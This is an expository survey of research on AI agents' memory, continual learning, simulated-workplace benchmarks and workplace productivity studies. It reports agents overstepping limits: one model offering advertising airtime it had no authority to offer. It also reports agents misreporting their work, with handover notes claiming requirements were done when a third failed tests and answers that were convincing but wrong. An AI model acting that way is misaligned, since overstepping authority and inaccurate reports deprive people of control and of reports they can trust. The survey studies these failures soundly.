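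Notes often go out of date without anyone saying so. If the dentists mention that they have hired two more hygienists, the number of chairs in the notes is probably wrong. *STALE* (2026) tests models on 400 such situations. Models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always act on the new information. They were also easily misled by questions based on the old fact, such as "Which delivery slot suits all twelve chairs?" Changes with knock-on effects were especially difficult. The budget cut in week three is an example, because it may rule out the sofa, supplier and delivery date that the agent has already noted.

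Mistakes in saved work last in the same way. An agent can leave a bad conversation behind by starting a new one, but it will still read the same faulty file. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found that leading models damaged about 25% of a document's content over 20 edits, even though every edit began in a fresh session. *Beyond Semantic Organization* recommends checking a note before the agent relies on it, and going back to the last sound version when a check fails. For the dental project, the account manager could read one page of current facts each week to check it, including the budget, the number of chairs and the days when the lift works.

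## Learning from correction and adapting to a workplace

A weekly page of facts can keep an agent's notes about the dental practice accurate, but it doesn't make the agent better at managing clients. Suppose the agent tells the dentists their desks will arrive on Tuesday when the supplier hasn't confirmed the date. The account manager objects, and the agent writes in its notes, "Don't give a client a delivery date until the supplier confirms it." The agent has stored the correction, but someone who had learned from it would also keep quiet about a discount the sales director hadn't approved, and would still tell a dentist the showroom's opening hours without asking anyone.

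Storage would have let the model remember the preferences of the lawyer in the NANDA report, but it might not have stopped the repeated mistakes. Challapally and colleagues are right that the models people use at work learn very little on the job. But in simulated workplaces, agents often fail to act on information they already have about what they should do, and more information doesn't fix that.

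### Why the weights stay fixed

An agent can keep what it learns in the model's weights or in the files and instructions around the model. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test in which an agent must pass one assignment before it gets the next, defines learning as an update after each experience:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the weights, and s is everything else the agent retains, such as notes and written procedures. The process U turns the experience e into a change. Continual learning means making such updates so that the agent's later work improves and it keeps useful older skills. Adding the account manager's correction to the notes changes s but not θ.

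In most products, the model's parameters change only when the developer releases a new model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) attributes this to the cost of training infrastructure, the risk of losing old skills, and the need to repeat evaluations and safety checks after every update.

Training a model on new examples can damage its old skills because it changes weights that those skills also depend on. A model trained heavily on the furniture firm's emails might get better at writing to dentists but worse at Spanish or arithmetic. Researchers call this loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting. Developers can limit it by mixing older material into the training, but that makes each update more expensive.

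Feedback is also scarce at work, where an agent usually gets one attempt at each task and often can't tell why it succeeded. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system built for these conditions, which updates a model's weights from single attempts while customers keep using it through an ordinary chat connection. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) calls learning from very few training steps important but underexplored, although such learning is closer than most research to what a deployed system would have to do.

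Testing may be the hardest obstacle to using models that keep learning in high-stakes work. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs all apply to one specific set of weights. A hospital that had tested a dose calculator on 300 cases would have to repeat them after every update, and if the model updated itself each night, the hospital would never be using the version it had tested. The paper proposes confining the updates so that the released file stays the same, but leaves one of the eight steps in its argument unresolved.

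Finally, one set of weights usually serves many customers. If a developer trained it on the lawyer's corrections, her drafting preferences could affect other firms' contracts, and details about her clients might leak into them. A separate copy for each firm would avoid this, but someone would have to train and test every copy.

### What a model can learn within its context window

A model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour during a conversation by picking up a pattern from examples or corrections in its context window, which is called in-context learning. If the account manager pastes in three emails she has rewritten, the next draft will probably be shorter and friendlier, even if she never states a rule.

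This works quickly and doesn't risk harming the model's other skills, but it lasts only as long as the text stays in the context window. The next session starts with the original behaviour unless the software supplies the examples again. Examples can also be ambiguous. If all three emails went to dentists, they don't show whether she wants short emails for dentists or for everyone. A new colleague would be unsure too, but would find out within a few weeks by seeing what she sends to other clients.

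*Learning on the Job* tests how much an agent can improve by storing experience, without changing its weights. The baseline agent could only look things up in a fixed set of documents. A second agent was told after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and its success rate on a single attempt rose to 1.6 times the baseline. When it also received the correct resolution after each failure, that rate reached 2.6 times the baseline. With these corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved, but the other 62 remained unsolved.

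These are large gains, but some of them probably come from storage rather than learning. The agent retained 88% of its solutions from one trial to the next, which is useful if the same problem comes back. A customer service agent may well see the same parcel problem every week. Xu and colleagues tested memory systems on separate software bugs and found almost no gain. Together, these results suggest that stored experience helps most when work repeats, and most of the work in the dental project does not repeat.

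Changing the weights and storing experience can also support each other. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two and finds signs that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its stored experience. Agents often ignore relevant notes, and a developer might be able to train a model once, before release, to use its notes better, so that firms would not have to update the weights themselves.

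### The first day and the first three months

A new account manager needs most of a week to read the firm's handbook and will have forgotten some of it by the time they finish. An AI agent can read it in about a minute, so it may have the advantage on the first day.

Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, come close to testing this. They built 100 simulated workdays in 60 occupations, with other language models playing the colleagues, and had 54 professionals do the same job as the agents with the same introductory material. The technical work, such as updating a schedule, is deliberately easy, and the difficulty is in knowing what needs approval, what is confidential and when to wait. The average agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion. Task selection doesn't explain the agents' lead, because every task was one that at least one of four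 leading models had failed at least once.

In one task, the agent acts as a television programming director when a network broadcast displaces a local show that an advertiser has paid for. The agent may not offer the advertiser another slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. In three attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the study, got everything right once and twice offered airtime it had no authority to offer. Across the whole study, it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 84.0% of tasks, and all three times on 50.0%.

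A person who had made that offer would remember the sales manager's reaction for years, and would also build up the kind of knowledge that made METR's maintainer so much faster than the outsider. The agent starts its next workday as it started the last, unless someone has written the lesson down.

Writing lessons down does help. In *Our Bitter Lesson About Work*, Zinner (2026) describes correcting Claude's slides repeatedly, then turning the corrections into a file of instructions with the company template, the brand book and an example presentation. Zinner then no longer had to explain the same layout every week. Written instructions also have some advantages over an employee's habits, since a manager can read them, delete a bad one, and quickly give the rest to many other agents.

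But somebody has to notice each lesson and put it into words, and that never happens for much of what an employee picks up in the first few months. Terry (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that several teams at a large technology company shared as a colleague. Its arrival caused breakdowns, some of them over the unspoken rules of working together. A handbook may state who approves a discount, but it probably won't mention that the practice manager likes a phone call before getting bad news by email.

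### A working day with new events

Testing whether an agent adapts to changing conditions is easier than testing lasting learning, because it can be done in one day. Wong (2026), in *ORGWorld*, tested 18 models in 56 simulated companies, each for a nine-hour workday with nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent handles routine duties while keeping a project moving across several departments, and only colleagues can do some parts of the project. New events during the day require the agent to change its priorities without dropping work it has already started. The company handbook has 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

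A program checks the business results, the deadlines and whether the agent did anything forbidden. The agent fails the whole day if it misses one duty or takes one forbidden action. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the 56 workdays, equivalent to 39 days, and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%. Thirteen models completed less than 20%.

Fable 5.2's score is high for such a strict standard. The task doesn't require any change to the weights, because the model can receive the handbook and the day's events through its context window. So a model with fixed weights can adapt to new conditions, at least within a single day. All the models had the same handbook and colleagues, so most of the difference between their scores must come from how well each model used them.

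ORGWorld is probably easier to work in than a real office. Barres and colleagues note that its coworkers have pre-written lines, whereas real ones can take offence or change their minds. It also can't show whether an agent would do better on its second day at the same company.

### Software assignments with scattered requirements

Results are much worse in *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), where agents take on 101 software assignments, each in a different real code repository, at a simulated company with 26 colleagues. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026) gives many of the details. The agent starts with a briefing of about 200 words. The rest of the information it needs is spread across documents, old chats and an average of six colleagues, and some of it conflicts. The agent has eight hours to find out what to build, build it, test it and write a handover note. An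 assignment counts as complete only if the code passes every hidden test.

GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7, although each passed nearly two thirds of the individual tests for new features. No other model completed more than one. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues no messages on average, and so learned about 2% of the requirements they held.

Opus 5.5 was much better at asking questions. Xuan found that it sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but it still obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait.

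The agent also failed to carry out requirements it had obtained. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed at the coding stage, even though the agent had the requirement. In 49 runs, it stopped before finishing the assignment. Its handover notes were also unreliable. Of the 826 requirements it reported as done, 255 (31%) failed their tests.

### What happens when agents have every requirement

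In Xuan's control condition, two models received the complete requirements at the start, so they no longer had to ask anyone for them. This distinguishes failures caused by missing information from other failures.

| Model | Information at the start | New-feature tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Short briefing | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All requirements | About 79% | 8 of 101 |
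| Seed Evolving | Short briefing | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | All requirements | About 55% | 1 of 101 |

In the control condition, GPT-6 Astra received every requirement that a perfect memory of the company's conversations would have given it, and it still left 93 assignments unfinished. If agents failed mainly because they lacked context or had forgotten what colleagues told them in earlier sessions, this condition should have raised completions a great deal.

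The extra information did help, since both models passed about 16 percentage points more tests with it. Full completion is a strict measure that can hide such a gain. If an assignment has 20 independent requirements and the agent meets each one 79% of the time, it will meet all 20 less than 1% of the time. To finish half of such assignments, it would need to meet each requirement about 97% of the time. The 16-point gain would therefore help a firm that has a programmer finish the agent's work, but not one that delegates the whole assignment.

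The control condition also does not rule out two kinds of memory failure. First, an agent can read every requirement at the start and lose track of one while editing files later. Xuan concludes that keeping track of requirements from the first question to the handover is a central difficulty, which depends partly on memory within the task. Second, the agents had no earlier assignments to learn from, whereas a programmer whose boss had sent back ten assignments for being incomplete would probably check the eleventh more carefully.

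This single benchmark has other limits. With 8 successes in 101 attempts, the true completion rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. The control covered two models, and the detailed analysis of failures covered only Opus 5.5. One language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the colleagues, and real engineers might answer more helpfully or more slowly.

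It is also unclear how well people would do. Barres and colleagues found no comparable benchmark, including SWE-CoWork and ORGWorld, that reports scores for people in the agent's position. The reference solutions in SWE-CoWork add nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average. Few newly hired programmers could write that much in eight hours, so 8% may be a poor result for a delegate but no worse than a person would get.

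### Whether learning is the main missing ability

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that agents have to keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their case that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating. No developer could have taught a model in advance, for example, which of the furniture firm's suppliers exaggerates its delivery times. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

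CoworkerBench offers them some support. Agents were competitive with professionals when both were new to the job, which suggests that what people gain over the following months accounts for some of their advantage in real work. Stronger models may still lack some of what a workplace teaches. Models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index correlated strongly with their results on most of CoworkerBench's checks (0.87), but only weakly with whether they kept confidences (0.30). Similarly, extra reasoning reduced failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%.

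However, stronger models have been making some learning unnecessary. A month after describing the slide instructions, Zinner noticed that colleagues were sending much better presentations, apparently without using any such instructions. This is one person's impression, but it fits the wide spread of scores in ORGWorld, where the best model completed more than three times as many workdays as most of the others without any time to learn the job.

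The failures in SWE-CoWork also suggest this. An agent shouldn't need three months at a particular company to learn that it should follow up on an unanswered question, or that "done" means the tests pass. These habits are the same everywhere, so a developer can train them once for all customers. Programs can check many of them, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

Continual learning would matter most for knowledge that is both local and unwritten. An agent can read local rules that are written down, and the next model may have general skills that this one lacks. The practice manager's wish for a phone call is local and unwritten, and the agent could currently keep it only as a note. A note would often be enough for one preference, but a colleague who has worked there for three months has learned hundreds and knows which one applies without looking it up.

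The simulated workplaces therefore provide evidence against a lack of learning being the main reason agents fail within a day. They provide much weaker evidence about a six-week project, where the same mistake can recur many times. Researchers could study these longer periods by keeping an agent at one simulated company for three months, correcting it as a manager would, and counting how often it repeats a mistake in a form that its notes don't mention.

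## Measured effects on drafting, customer support and other short tasks

An AI that can't run a six-week project may still help someone answer emails. Researchers measure that help by comparing people doing the same work with and without AI. The best-known comparisons used models from 2023 or earlier, so their exact figures are out of date, but they are still the clearest evidence of who gains from AI in short work. In writing and customer support, people got more done with no loss of average quality. On a business problem that researchers had picked because it would mislead the AI, people did worse with AI than without it. The effect on whole jobs was much smaller than on single tasks.

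### Writing with ChatGPT in early 2023

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave two writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each was a 20-to-30-minute job such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, with a bonus for good work. After the first task, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

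On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40%) less, and its grades were 18% higher (0.45 standard deviations). A fifth of the ChatGPT group never used it, and 10% to 20% of the control group did, so the effect on people who used ChatGPT was probably larger.

The experiment mostly measured delegation rather than assistance, because most users hardly changed what ChatGPT wrote. In the ChatGPT group, 33% said they submitted its first draft unedited. Another 53% said they edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and those who edited longer didn't get better grades. Graders also marked some raw ChatGPT output, and participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than the raw output did.

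The tasks suited delegation to AI because they called for clear, fairly generic prose and didn't depend on precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. But an account manager who has AI draft a reply about missing chairs has to check the delivery date, which uses up some of the time saved.

Two weeks after the experiment, participants who used ChatGPT in their own jobs rated its usefulness at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of those not using it at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked context about their customers or products. The experiment still affected habits after two months, when 42% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the others.

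### Suggested replies in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 3 million chats handled by 5,172 customer support workers doing their normal jobs, mostly in the Philippines, for a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI tool built on GPT-3, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The tool assisted workers by following each chat and suggesting replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. The workers remained responsible for every message.

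There were too few trainers to give everyone the tool at once, so people on the same team got it at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how workers' results changed after they got the tool with how other workers' results changed over the same months. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because managers chose who went first, and the workers they chose were already solving more problems per hour. Accounting for differences between individuals and for their growing experience lowered the estimated gain in problems solved per hour from 24% to 15%. An earlier pilot with about 50 workers, half of them randomly assigned to the tool, gave similar results, although the researchers couldn't identify its original control group.

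Chats became 8.5% shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved, already 82%, rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points, and customer satisfaction did not change noticeably.

These chats were short, at about 40 minutes on average, but often not simple, and workers spent most of that time finding out what was wrong. The tool shortened chats about the most common topics, such as payroll and account access, by about 10%, those about fairly rare topics by 14%, and those about the rarest by 11%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it helped less with common problems because workers already knew how to deal with them. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that AI helps most with the most routine work.

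### The consultants and the clothing company

In May and June 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the results.

About half of the consultants worked on an idea for a new shoe. They had 90 minutes for 18 subtasks, including listing ten ideas, choosing a name and writing copy for a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked roughly 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher.

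The other consultants had one task, which was to advise the head of a clothing company on whether to invest in its men's, women's or children's brand to increase revenue. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had up to an hour to write a recommendation.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) |
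|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interview notes. Its answer was misleading because so much of it was sound, and a consultant who checked its figures against the spreadsheet would have found nothing wrong. The quality of the writing didn't reveal the error either. Graders who didn't know the correct answer rated recommendations written with AI as more coherent, even among the incorrect ones. The consultants who had the prompting overview did worst, though the difference between the two AI groups could plausibly be due to chance.

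The time saved was not worth the extra mistakes. For every 100 consultants, using GPT-4 without the overview saved about 11 hours but led to 14 more wrong recommendations, which is less than an hour saved per extra mistake. A company that invests in the wrong brand would lose far more than an hour of a consultant's time.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe AI's abilities as having a "jagged frontier", meaning that two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of what AI can do. But their two tasks also differed in length and structure. The shoe exercise was a series of short questions averaging five minutes each, while the clothing case took people 38 minutes and required them to combine two kinds of evidence. METR estimates GPT-4's 50% time horizon on software tasks at 3.5 minutes. The results are therefore equally consistent with a jagged frontier and with AI doing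 worse on longer, more interdependent work.

The experiment also cannot show how common such tasks were, because the researchers deliberately looked for one. Ethan Mollick, a member of the team, explains in *centaurs and cyborgs* that they struggled to find a problem that skilled people would reliably solve and the AI would not. They settled on one where the AI's answer would be "wrong, but convincing".

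### Whether newer models would fall into the same trap

Current models would probably do better on the clothing case. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested leading models on open-ended questions about business-school cases and found that they perform well when judged against solutions written for instructors. The scoring uses a list of points that a good answer should contain, so it should catch omissions like GPT-4's, but it doesn't penalise false or unsupported claims. Some models may also have seen some of the cases in training.

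A good average across many cases is only indirect evidence that a model would find the one detail that changes the answer. In Epoch AI's October 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra presented missing answers as a finding about other models. GPT-4 had made a similar mistake, processing the numbers but overlooking what explained them.

Which tasks are risky has certainly changed. In *The Shape of AI* (December 2025), Mollick argues that AI's abilities were still jagged, but that very hard mathematics had recently moved inside the frontier. Someone who learned in 2023 not to trust AI with mathematics would now be avoiding one of its strengths. Experience can also lead to too much trust, if a user who has seen a new model solve ten hard problems stops reading the interview notes.

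### Why novices often gained most

In all three studies, the weakest performers improved most. Among the consultants working on the shoe, those in the bottom half on an earlier test improved by 31% and those in the top half by 11%. The least skilled fifth of support workers solved 36% more problems per hour with the tool, while the most skilled fifth saw no significant change. Noy and Zhang found that people with low grades on the first writing task gained one to two points with ChatGPT, while people with high grades did not improve. Both groups saved about ten minutes, so weaker writers gained more in quality but not in speed.

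The simplest explanation is that when people submit an AI's work, they all get roughly the same quality. Suppose ChatGPT writes emails that score 5 out of 7. Someone who usually scores 3 gains two points by sending one, while someone who usually scores 5 only saves time. The writing experiment fits this well. The correlation between people's scores on the first and second tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it.

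By the same logic, someone who usually scores 6 would lose a point. Something like this may have happened to the best support workers, who solved a slightly smaller share of problems after getting the tool and had slightly less satisfied customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool distracted them or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. These workers followed the tool's suggestions more often over time.

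The support tool also passed on experts' methods, because its developer gave extra weight in training to chats by top performers. New workers were in effect getting advice from the top performers, who were getting their own advice back. After two months, workers who had the tool from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach.

Some of this improvement seems to have been real learning. The tool occasionally crashed, and workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it. Only those who had followed its suggestions closely in their first month showed this gain. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the chats during outages may have been unusual.

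The advantage for novices depends on the AI's answer being good enough to use, and experience probably helps people notice when it isn't. Consultants with shorter tenure were about 12 percentage points less likely to solve the clothing case, although that figure combines people with and without AI. Noy and Zhang suggested at the outset that AI could widen the gap between workers if skilled people used it better. That seems more likely with agents than with a chatbot that drafts emails, because delegating a larger task means specifying it clearly and judging a result that may have taken hours of work. But METR found that AI slowed experienced software developers in early 2025, so knowing the work well doesn't guarantee a gain.

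### From minutes saved to a whole job

A large saving on one task can be a small saving on a job. If a person spends a share s of their working time on tasks that AI can help with, and AI cuts the time for those tasks by a fraction r, the saving across the job is:

total saving = s × r

Someone who spends a tenth of the week on the kind of writing Noy and Zhang tested would save 40% of that tenth, or 4% of the week. This assumes they use AI every time and that checking takes no longer than it did in the experiment.

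Measured effects across whole jobs are small. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and in 2024, and linked their answers to employment data. The workers were in 11 occupations whose tasks chatbots could do or help with. According to the abstract reproduced in University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*, the average time saving was 3%. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 1%.

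In a 37-hour week, a 3% time saving is about 67 minutes, or 13 minutes a day. A worker who finishes the day's emails 13 minutes early will usually still go home at the same time, so recorded hours needn't fall. Some of the saved time may go into new work, since Humlum and Vestergaard also found that chatbots created new job tasks. They found no effect on earnings, which they attribute partly to productivity gains only weakly raising wages.

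The 3% saving is compatible with the much larger gain in customer support. Support workers spend nearly all their time on chats, so s is close to 1, and another customer is usually waiting when they finish. Emails are a small part of the account manager's job. The job also involves waiting for desks to arrive and for dentists to decide what they want, and faster emails won't shorten those waits.

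Measuring only speed can also miss benefits. Customers were more polite to support workers who had the tool and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new workers left. Brynjolfsson and colleagues quote industry estimates that annual turnover in US contact centres is 60% and that each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000, so keeping staff could be worth as much to the company as shorter chats. The researchers had no data on wages or overall hiring, so they could not tell whether the company shared the gains with its workers or eventually employed fewer of them.

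The Danish figures describe chatbots from before 2025. Better models could raise them by saving more time on each short task or by being useful for more of the job. The saving on each task is limited. The ChatGPT group in the writing experiment still took about 16 minutes, so even an AI that did the whole task could save only about 16 more. Using AI for more of the job has more potential. If s doubled and r stayed the same, the Danish saving would rise from 3% to 6%.

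Published research will be slow to show whether that has happened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the final version of their study in 2025, more than four years after the company began introducing its tool. A firm that wants to know how current AI affects its staff could give a tool to a random half of a team for a few months. The firm should count finished orders and complaints as well as the minutes spent on each email.

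## Measured effects on longer projects, and the cost of checking

The workers in those early trials mostly did tasks that took less than an hour. In a longer project, each piece also has to fit decisions that people made months or years before. The best evidence on how AI affects such work comes from METR's studies of software developers. In early 2025, AI slowed experienced developers down. By early 2026 it was probably speeding them up, but nobody has a good estimate of how much, partly because many developers no longer want to work without it. On some long tasks, checking the results uses up all the time the AI saves.

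### Sixteen developers in their own projects

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The projects were about ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code on average, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed bug fixes, new features and other work that the project needed anyway, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.

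The developers could use any AI tool, or none, on the tasks where AI was allowed. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. After adjusting for task difficulty, the researchers found that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, according to the developers' forecasts.

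The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they misjudged the effect of AI rather than the work itself.

Becker and colleagues had asked the developers to break up anything longer than two hours, so the trial is evidence about complexity and context more than about length. An earlier trial shows how much these matter. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes this trial, in which freelance developers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote a basic web server 56% faster than those without it. The task was self-contained, with no existing code to fit in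 with. At the time, Copilot ran on a weaker model than the ones in METR's trial, so the model's ability can't explain why it helped more.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other nine.

Two of the likely causes of the slowdown come from how well the developers knew their projects. They needed less help, and AI slowed them more on familiar kinds of task. They also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving old data, and found this kind of knowledge very hard to explain to the model.

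The size of the projects was probably a third cause, since developers reported that the AI sometimes made strange edits in unrelated parts of the code. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and wrote the code by hand.

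None of this fully explains the slowdown, because the developers could have stopped using AI whenever it was making them slower. The likely remaining cause is that they didn't notice. If they thought AI was saving a fifth of their time, they had no reason to stop using it.

Checking alone doesn't account for the extra time either. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, but the screen recordings show that reviewing and cleaning up AI output took only about 9% of their time when they used AI, or about 11 of the 119 minutes in the example. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, and were idle slightly more often.

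A common objection to the result is that the developers were inexperienced with Cursor, which only 44% had used before. But AI slowed those who had used it about as much as the others, and the developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Becker and colleagues consider it unclear whether inexperience contributed to the slowdown, or whether developers contributed to it by overusing AI because they were in an experiment. They also warn that comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence with only 16 developers.

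Domenic Denicola, who took part in the trial, maintains jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He found the agent surprisingly bad at matching the project's style, even with many examples in neighbouring folders, so he had to keep checking its work. One AI-assisted task he had expected to take 30 minutes took more than four hours. He enjoyed some repetitive tasks more with AI because getting the agent to do everything became a game, but he doesn't think this made them faster.

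That may help explain why 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. It may also help explain why they misjudged their speed, since an hour of dull work may feel shorter if AI makes it more pleasant.

### What people mean by a gain

People still report large gains from AI. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, respondents put the value of their work with AI tools at a median of 1.4 to 2 times what it would otherwise have been. METR says there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect, which seems right given how badly the developers in its trial misjudged their own speed.

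The survey asked about value because speed can be misleading even when people judge it correctly. Suppose the account manager uses AI to make a 3D model of the dentists' waiting room in half an hour, when it would have taken two days by hand. The account manager would never have made the model without AI, and if the dentists would have been happy with a sketch, the time saved is worth little.

Counting output has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code into the main codebase per day as they did before AI. One of METR's *Notes* argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes it plausible that coding agents have more than doubled what an individual researcher there gets done. That would be a very large effect, but much less than eightfold.

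### The follow-up that developers avoided

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomized whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reported the results in February. In this table, a plus sign means tasks took longer with AI, and a minus sign means they took less time.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
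|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | -4% | -15% to +9% |

The minus signs in these results are easy to misread. METR describes the second result as "a speedup of -18%", which means that the developers took 18% less time, not that they slowed down. Denicola also writes the interval for the first trial with minus signs, but there they mean that AI made developers slower.

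Both of the later estimates lean towards a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, because METR considers the data too unreliable for that. (If the figure were right, the boost would actually be 22%, since people who need 18% less time for each task can do 22% more tasks.)

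The data are unreliable mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, a 90% time saving. The experiment was missing the tasks on which AI was most likely to save that much time.

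Another problem was that one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some developers also ran an agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken. Counting all the time the agent was running would make AI look slower than it was, and counting only the minutes spent on prompts would make it look faster.

METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. TFD's reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found a speed-up of 6% overall, with 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. This suggests that developers had some idea of where AI would help, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because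 it made the difference larger. After a rough adjustment for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that favour AI, TFD estimated a speed-up of 20%.

### Comparing one model with another

If developers won't work without AI, researchers can still compare two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which all participants had the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples.) METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Each participant had up to eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

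This result doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. If a person could reach the same performance alone in six hours, Opus 4.6 would slow people down by a third and Fable 5 would save them about a quarter of their time. If it would take a person 20 hours, both models would save more than half. In either case, people would work 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's engineers, has a similar limit. The engineers had been able to use other forms of GitHub Copilot for years, so the study can only measure what the newer agents added.

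The pilot's task also suited AI unusually well. Anyone can check a script's speed by running it, and a script can usually be made a little faster, so there is room for a better model to produce better results. In everyday programming, better models may make less difference. Hua (2026) tested this with a natural experiment in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Hua compared 297 of them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

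The share of code changes that developers merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, with a confidence interval from -1.4 to +4.3. Hua also looked at five model upgrades in 2026 and found no rise in that share. The number of changes developers merged each week didn't clearly rise either.

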